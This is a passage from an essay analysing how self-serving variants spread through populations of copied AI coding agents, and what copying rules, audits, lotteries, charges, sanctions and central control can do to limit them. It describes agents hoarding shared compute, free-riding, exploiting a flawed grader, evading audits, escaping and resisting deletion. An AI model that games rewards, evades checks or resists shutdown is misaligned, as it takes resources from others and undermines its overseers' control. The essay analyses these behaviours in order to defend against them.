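If the log names only agent A as the parent of an agent merged from A and B, the company will mistake a trait inherited from B for the result of biased mutation during copying. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) notes that the usual Price equation leaves out this kind of mixing, though a later version of the equation includes it. Crediting each parent with half a copy would correct the count of copies, but the change from parent to copy could still be large because a merged agent's behaviour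 is often not halfway between its parents'.

A short history is harder to fix. *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (2013) shows that tests based on changes in a variant's share miss weak selection, because chance obscures it, and can miss very strong selection, because the takeover may finish between samples. In the six-week takeover under the Friday ranking, someone who looked every four weeks would see 1, 13 and 20 self-serving agents, which gives only two changes to analyse. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018) reports that one such test works poorly when a variant's share is close to 0% or 100%. The shares alone are therefore least informative while the variant is rare, which is when it is easiest to remove.

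## How changes to the copying rule limit the spread

Tests of variants' shares are least able to detect a self-serving variant while it is rare, so a company that waits for clear evidence of selection will usually act late. It can change the copying rule in advance so that even an unnoticed variant spreads slowly or not at all. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations here follow a variant in a large pool that starts with 0.1% of the places and multiplies 1.1 times as fast as the other agents (R = 1.1). Without intervention, it fills half the pool after 73 rounds.

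### Making new copies from a reference copy

A *reference copy* is a stored, checked version of an agent. Under the strictest rule, the Friday script still ranks the twenty agents and shuts down the worst five, but it fills the empty places with the reference copy instead of copies of the winners. A self-serving agent can then keep its own place but never gain a second one. In the Price equation, the transmission term cancels any increase from the covariance term.

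A looser rule allows ordinary copying but resets the whole pool to the reference copy at intervals. The odds formula puts the variant at 10.5% after 50 rounds, so a reset every 50 rounds keeps it below about 11%, even if it reappears at 0.1% right after each reset. Its average share over the 50 rounds is 2.3%, because it is rare for most of that time. With a reset every 100 rounds, the average is 28%. The right interval depends on the fastest variant the company might face. A variant that doubles every week, as a top scorer does under the Friday ranking, passes 11% in seven weeks.

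Vaccine makers adopted a similar rule in the 1940s. The yellow fever vaccine is a live virus that researchers weakened by *serial passage*, growing each batch from the one before. *Testing the genomic stability of the Brazilian yellow fever vaccine strain* puts the two main vaccine strains at 195 and 204 passages. But the virus kept changing with further passages. *17DD and 17D-213/77 Yellow Fever Substrains Trigger a Balanced Cytokine Profile* reports that between 1938 and 1941, some strains came to produce only weak immunity and others became more dangerous to the nervous system. Manufacturers then switched to *seed lots*, in which they produce one large batch, test it thoroughly, and make later batches from that stock instead of from the latest batch. The stock sometimes needs replacing. In the 1970s, developers made a new seed lot free of contaminants, which other manufacturers could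 use from 1977.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed the same for *emulations*, hypothetical programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do human work. An employer would save an emulation in a well-rested state, test copies of it in staged situations, and inspect the software directly. Copies of that saved state would then do the work. The employer would delete each copy after a short time, before experience could change its values, and start a fresh one. For jobs that require learning, the employer could save a new state after the emulation had learned the necessary skills and copy that instead.

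Shulman expected resets to raise productivity as well, since every copy would work at its peak, so competition might encourage employers to use them. But if a riskier modification made emulations more productive, the same competition would push employers to adopt it. Shulman also noted that a government could staff an army or police force with billions of copies that never change their minds, which could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

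Emulations might resist deletion, so Shulman's scheme relies on ones that accept it. A language-model agent without lasting memory already starts every session from the same state. Adding memory removes this protection. Resetting the weights and prompts is also not enough if the agents keep reading the same notes.

The main drawback is that useful traits also spread less. A variant that is really better at fixing bugs, with the same R of 1.1, also stays below 11%. The company can recover some of the lost improvement by testing promising agents and making the best one the new reference copy. However, this is also a copying rule. It selects much less often than the Friday script, but a mistake is worse because any hidden trait in the new reference copy goes from a few agents to all of them at once.

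### Checking agents and removing carriers

Suppose the company finds and removes a fraction a of the variant's carriers each round and refills their places from the other agents. The variant's growth relative to the rest falls from R to R(1 − a). It shrinks if this is below one, which means that

a > 1 − 1/R.

To shrink a variant that grows by 10% per round (R = 1.1), the company has to remove more than 9.1% of its carriers each round. If the variant doubles every round, the company has to remove more than half. A harsh ranking makes the variants it favors spread faster, so every other safeguard has to be stronger.

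Removal does not eliminate the variant if edits to prompts or weights keep producing it. If a fraction μ of the other agents' copies turn into the variant each round, its share settles at

μ / (1 − R(1 − a)).

With μ at 0.1% and 20% removal, the share settles at 0.001 / 0.12, or about 0.8%. It settles at 10% with 10% removal, just above the threshold, and at 0.2% with 50% removal. The company gains a lot by raising removal from 10% to 20%, but little by raising it further.

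The removal rate is the share of agents inspected multiplied by the chance that an inspection catches a carrier. If that chance is 80%, the company must inspect a quarter of its agents every round to remove 20% of the carriers. Suppose an inspection also has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless agent. In a pool of 1,000 agents with the variant at 0.8%, a round of inspections then removes about two carriers and twelve harmless agents. A second, more careful inspection of the flagged agents would save most of the twelve.

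All of this assumes that the check is equally likely to catch each carrier. A version that the check never catches still has an R of 1.1 and keeps spreading, as in the earlier example with 100 agents.

### Choosing some parents at random

The company can also weaken selection, for example by picking half the parents by score and half at random. The variant's advantage then roughly halves, to an R of about 1.05, and the variant takes about 142 rounds to reach half the pool instead of 73. Weaker selection reduces the covariance term for every trait, including those nobody measures, and doesn't require the company to recognise the variant.

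Choosing half the parents at random also makes good traits spread half as fast. In the earlier example with bug fixes, it would cut the weekly gain from 1.8 fixes to 0.9. The method also helps less in a small pool, where chance already matters a lot. By the Moran formula, a single agent's chance of taking over a pool of twenty falls from 10.7% at R = 1.1 to 7.6% at R = 1.05, and is still 5% when copying is completely random.

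Random copying also doesn't prevent biased changes during copying. For example, the rewording of prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' control may have been biased.

Weaker selection may also protect cooperation, because a free-rider then gains fewer extra copies from outperforming its neighbours. Funding lotteries in science offer a model for choosing by lot which agents to copy. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) simulates science in which careless methods spread because they produce more publications, even if no scientist means to cheat. In the simulation, a modified lottery, which draws at random among proposals that meet a standard of rigour, slowed that spread.

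The company could likewise set a standard, such as fixes that last at least a month, and draw parents at random from the agents that meet it. Agents would gain nothing by scoring above the standard, so most of their incentive to take extra compute would disappear. Unlike picking half the parents at random, this method still excludes every agent below the standard. The method fails if agents can meet the standard without doing the work. The lottery in the simulation tested rigour rather than the number of publications, the measure that had caused the problem.

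### Scoring and copying whole teams

If the company scores each team by its total and copies all of that team's members equally, selection within teams stops. In the earlier example with two teams, this raised the share of contributors to 59% in one round instead of 51%.

Scoring teams instead of individuals gives the company less information about each agent. Twenty agents in four teams of five produce four scores a week instead of twenty. In the robot experiments, this loss of information was a handicap for mixed teams. Starting each team with copies of one agent avoids much of the problem.

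Copying whole teams can also shift the conflict from agents within a team to the teams themselves. If all four teams share one compute budget, a team that takes more than it gives back can outscore the other three and spread, as a single self-serving agent did. Each team therefore needs its own budget or must be charged for what it takes from the shared one.

### Charging for what agents use

In the earlier example of overuse, an agent ran extra tests that earned it 1 unit and took 3 units from a pool of twenty. Any charge above 1 unit would stop this behaviour from spreading. A charge of 3 units, the full damage, would still let an agent run extra tests when a difficult bug makes them worth more than 3. A fixed cap on tests per fix is simpler and limits the damage even when nobody knows the right charge, but it also blocks the extra tests for the difficult bug.

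Charging for compute doesn't stop free-riding, because the problem with free-riders is that they don't contribute. The company would also have to pay contributors. In the public goods example, each shared check required 1 unit of compute and was worth 3 units in total, or 0.15 to each of the twenty agents. If each of the other agents paid the author 0.15 for using the check, the author would end up 2 units ahead and the others would break even. Selection would then favour writing checks. This amounts to giving the author property rights over the check, and it requires a record of who benefited that agents can't falsify.

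Charges on resources have to come with a reliable payment for results, or they can do harm. When the arithmetic market charged for tokens but paid for any answer, right or wrong, accuracy fell to 10%.

### Baum's Hayek machine

In the 1990s, Eric Baum of the NEC Research Institute built a population of programs that ran entirely on such payments. He called it Hayek, after the economist. Earlier systems by John Holland used a similar idea but rarely linked more than a few programs into a working chain. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes the third version of Hayek. Its main task was a puzzle in which it had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. It received a reward equal to the height of the stack, but only for a complete copy.

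Every program, or agent, in Hayek had its own money. The system worked as follows:

1. Each agent tried out its program on a simulation of the current puzzle and estimated how much the resulting position would be worth.
2. It bid that amount, or all its money if it had less.
3. The highest bidder paid its bid to the winner of the previous auction and made its moves in the real puzzle.
4. It then received any reward from the puzzle, plus the winning bid in the next auction.
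5. Agents with enough money created mutated copies, gave them starting capital and took about a tenth of their profits.
6. Every agent paid a small tax on the instructions it ran. The system removed an agent once its money fell below its starting capital, and what was left went back to its creator.

Suppose agent A bids 5 and makes some useful moves. Agent B sees that it can finish from there, pays A 8 for the position and collects a reward of 10. A earns 3 and B earns 2. If agent C instead outbids B with 9 and scrambles the blocks, the next bidder will pay only 2 for the position, so C loses 7. A still gets its money, and a few such mistakes leave C without enough capital to survive.

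Some agent always owned the whole puzzle, agents traded only voluntarily, and in every trade one agent received exactly what another paid. Baum and Durdanovic argue that under these rules, if agents also accept only profitable trades, a new agent can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the puzzle. The first agents were random programs and far from rational, but those that overpaid went broke. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum had already claimed that new agents could enter the first version of the system only if they were expected to do better than their direct competitors.

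In Hayek, an agent could receive credit only as a payment from another agent or as a reward from the puzzle. This prevents an agent from doing what the heuristic H59 did in EURISKO, which was to take credit for others' discoveries. Baum and Durdanovic give EURISKO and Tierra as examples of systems without enforced property rights, in which a program can profit while harming the whole system.

Some experiments with Hayek broke its rules on purpose. When new agents arrived with money from outside, or a bug let agents create money, the agents quickly learned to exploit the new source and stopped cooperating on the puzzle. When the tax was high enough to drain money from the system, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random agents. The best runs charged one unit per million instructions, and rates above ten were too high. In another test, the winner of each auction was drawn by lot, with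 chances proportional to the bids, so outbidding everyone else no longer guaranteed that an owner kept the puzzle. These runs never solved stacks of more than six blocks. With the rules intact, Hayek solved almost all random problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while the competing methods managed at most about eight.

The failed lottery decided which agent acted next rather than which agents left copies, so it broke the link between owning a position and being paid for it. Its failure is therefore not evidence against choosing parents at random.

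According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), a later version of the design used auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, with a proof that an equilibrium of that market solves the whole problem optimally. The proof doesn't guarantee that evolving agents will reach that equilibrium. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* gave Hayek a one-bit memory and solved a toy problem with it, but left open how to scale the method.

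Hayek's rules would be hard to apply to the twenty coding agents. In Hayek, only one agent at a time could act on the puzzle, so its owner was always clear, but the coding agents all change the same software at once. Hayek's agents also had no way to fake the reward. Conserving money stops agents from creating false credit among themselves, but it doesn't stop them from earning money by exploiting a flawed grader, and the market then distributes that money like any other income. The DeepMind agents that exploited a flaw in their grader would have grown rich under these rules.

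### Letting agents sanction one another

Agents may notice self-serving behaviour that the company misses, so the company could let them punish it. Suppose an agent can spend 1 unit to remove 3 from another. In the pool with nineteen contributors and one free-rider, the free-rider has 12.85 units and each contributor has 11.85. If one contributor punishes the free-rider, the free-rider drops to 9.85 and no longer spreads. But the punisher drops to 10.85, a unit below the contributors who did nothing, so selection works against punishing. This is the *second-order free-rider problem*. Punishment also leaves the pool 4 units poorer, a loss it recovers only if the free-rider changes or disappears.

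Punishment raises contributions in experiments with people, but it didn't for the language models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered the models' contributions, whatever their size. The models also tended to punish those who contributed more. Revenge doesn't seem to explain this, because there was almost no link between being punished in one round and punishing in the next.

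Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared costly sanctions with other rules. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3 and instructed to care only about their own earnings, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could cheat by accepting a partner's goods and delivering nothing. The experimenters added 4 programs that always cheated after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. The figures are the honest agents' average earnings:

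| Rule | Rounds 1–50, no cheating programs | Rounds 151–200, sixteen of them | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mediator carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents choose their trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| An outside regulator fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
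| Complaints to a court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for sanctions to agents that left the punishing to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished, the market with sanctions should have done about as well as the one with messages only. It earned 41% less even before the cheating programs arrived. The agents may have punished honest partners, or traded less to avoid punishment.

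Each rule had only one run, so the smaller differences between them mean little, but the mediator's 29% lead and the 43% shortfall under sanctions are harder to attribute to chance. In a later test, Ng and Shen replaced the cheating programs with language models told to sabotage the market that had a mediator. The crudest saboteurs raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, and the most effective ones lowered them by 13%. Ng and Shen suggest that the crude ones served as extra trading partners, but chance variation between runs could be just as large.

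A mediator prevents cheating instead of punishing it, because once both partners hand a trade over to it, both must deliver. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four rules with six models and four games, and also found mediators and contracts the most effective. But in Ng and Shen's market, where agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, agents with contracts completed fewer than a quarter as many trades as agents with messages only.

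In *CoopEval*, the models all defected in one-off games without any such rule. Tewolde and colleagues then used the replicator equation to calculate what would happen if more successful models became more common. With these rules in place, selection made cooperation more frequent. Their Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can happen. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates on a player's behalf only if both players use it, and otherwise defects. Two players who use the mediator get 2 each, but a player who always defects gets only 1 against them, so use of the mediator spreads.

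The same device is weaker in a single pool. Suppose a mediator makes all twenty agents contribute if everyone signs up, and nobody otherwise. A single refusal then reduces every agent's earnings from 12 to 10. The agent that refused still earns the same as its neighbours, so only chance determines whether refusal spreads. With several pools, those where everyone signs would grow faster.

Sanctions may still work under other conditions. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* that punishment and learning from successful peers can produce cooperation in groups of language models that share a renewable resource. Their agents also voted on a common rule for how much to harvest, which may have helped them punish the right agents. However, the agents learned from descriptions of their peers' results, and the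 researchers did not copy the successful ones. Results also depend on the model. Ng and Shen cite *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), in which ordinary language models with a sanctioning option contributed 69% to 94% of what they could, while reasoning models contributed only 27% to 63%.

If the company wants agents to report one another, it should therefore supply the resources that reporting uses. When the 1 unit spent on punishing the free-rider is spread over the whole pool, each agent loses 0.05, and the agent that reports it loses nothing relative to the others. But rewarding reports would encourage false accusations, so someone would have to verify the reports.

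### Keeping authority over copying central

The measures so far depend on the company deciding which agents run. Müller and colleagues want people to keep that power over AI reproduction everywhere. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises their main recommendation as centralised human control that is "absolute and complete".

The calculation for audits suggests that imperfect control could stop a known variant, because escaped copies die out as long as each leaves fewer than one successor on average. The argument for stricter control is that each escape is another chance for a variant that is harder to remove to arise. In the earlier example, each escaped copy left 0.6 successors and a lineage averaged 2.5 copies. A hundred escapes a year would therefore produce 250 copies, any of which might inherit a change that makes it harder to remove. The benefit of preventing an escape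 is thus greater than the direct damage avoided.

Rana and Singh propose that developers of powerful agents keep records of every inherited part, including prompts, memories, tools and merged weights. Developers would release only digitally signed variants that they can revoke, and would test in advance whether shutdown works. No agent could rent computers or deploy itself without supervision. Rana and Singh argue that many current frameworks focus on a system's purpose and abilities, and so don't identify when it has become a population under selection. Their letter doesn't estimate how much these rules would cost.

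Open-weight models are the hardest to control because anyone who downloads one can copy it. A developer can stop publishing new weights but can't recall those already on other people's computers. Revoking a model's signature stops it only on computers that refuse to run unsigned models. Cloud companies could enforce such a check on their own machines, but governments would need far more intrusive measures to enforce it on private hardware. The check would also have to cover prompts and small sets of added weights, since these can turn a permitted model into a new variant. Complete central control would therefore require either keeping capable models closed or controlling much of the hardware that can run them.

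Giving a central authority control over copying would have serious drawbacks. Much of the research on merging, distillation and ancestry depends on open weights. The authority would also have great power over everyone else's AI, which is the danger Shulman saw in armies of identical copies. And one country's rules might not last if another gained an economic or military lead by ignoring them.

Müller and colleagues defend early action with the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. But nobody has shown that complete control would be cost-effective. Limits on agents that rent their own servers are much easier to justify on that basis than a ban on open weights.

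### Which measures combine well

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a reference copy | Stops copies from inheriting changes made in use | Useful learning | A flaw in the reference copy reaches every agent |
| Checking and removal | Lowers the variant's fitness | Inspections, and harmless agents removed | The check never catches some variants |
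| Random choice of parents | Shrinks the covariance for all traits | Slower improvement | Only delays a takeover |
| Team scoring and copying | Removes selection within teams | Less information about individuals | Teams exploit one another |
| Charges and property rights | Makes taking from the pool unprofitable | Metering and setting prices | Wrong prices or a flawed grader |
| Sanctions among agents | Lowers the fitness of agents that others punish | Losses for punishers and targets | Agents punish the wrong targets or leave it to others |
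| Central authority over copying | Limits who can make copies at all | Less openness, more concentrated power | Copies outside its reach |

Picking some parents at random makes audits much more effective. When audits remove 10% of carriers per round, the variant settles at 10% of the pool. If the company also picks half the parents at random, R falls to 1.05 and the variant settles at 1.8%. Removing 20% of carriers per round without random picks would lower the variant's share further, to 0.8%, but would take twice as many inspections.

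Reference copies fix a different weakness of audits, which is that variants the audits miss can still spread. In the example with 100 agents, the variant that the weekly check could not detect grew from 10 places to 27 in ten weeks. That variant could not have grown beyond 10 places if the company had filled every vacancy from a clean reference copy. The company must examine the reference copy by means other than the weekly check, because a variant that the check misses may otherwise end up as the reference copy.

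Team scoring also works better when all of a team's members start from the same reference copy, because the team then has no inherited free-riders. Giving each team its own budget then prevents teams from exploiting each other. Where teams have to share resources, charges can replace separate budgets.

Sanctions work poorly with the Friday ranking because it would retire the agents that spend their own resources on punishment. If the company keeps only one measure from the table, the reference copy is probably the best choice. The company can use it without knowing which traits are dangerous, and can still improve its agents by replacing the reference copy after careful tests.
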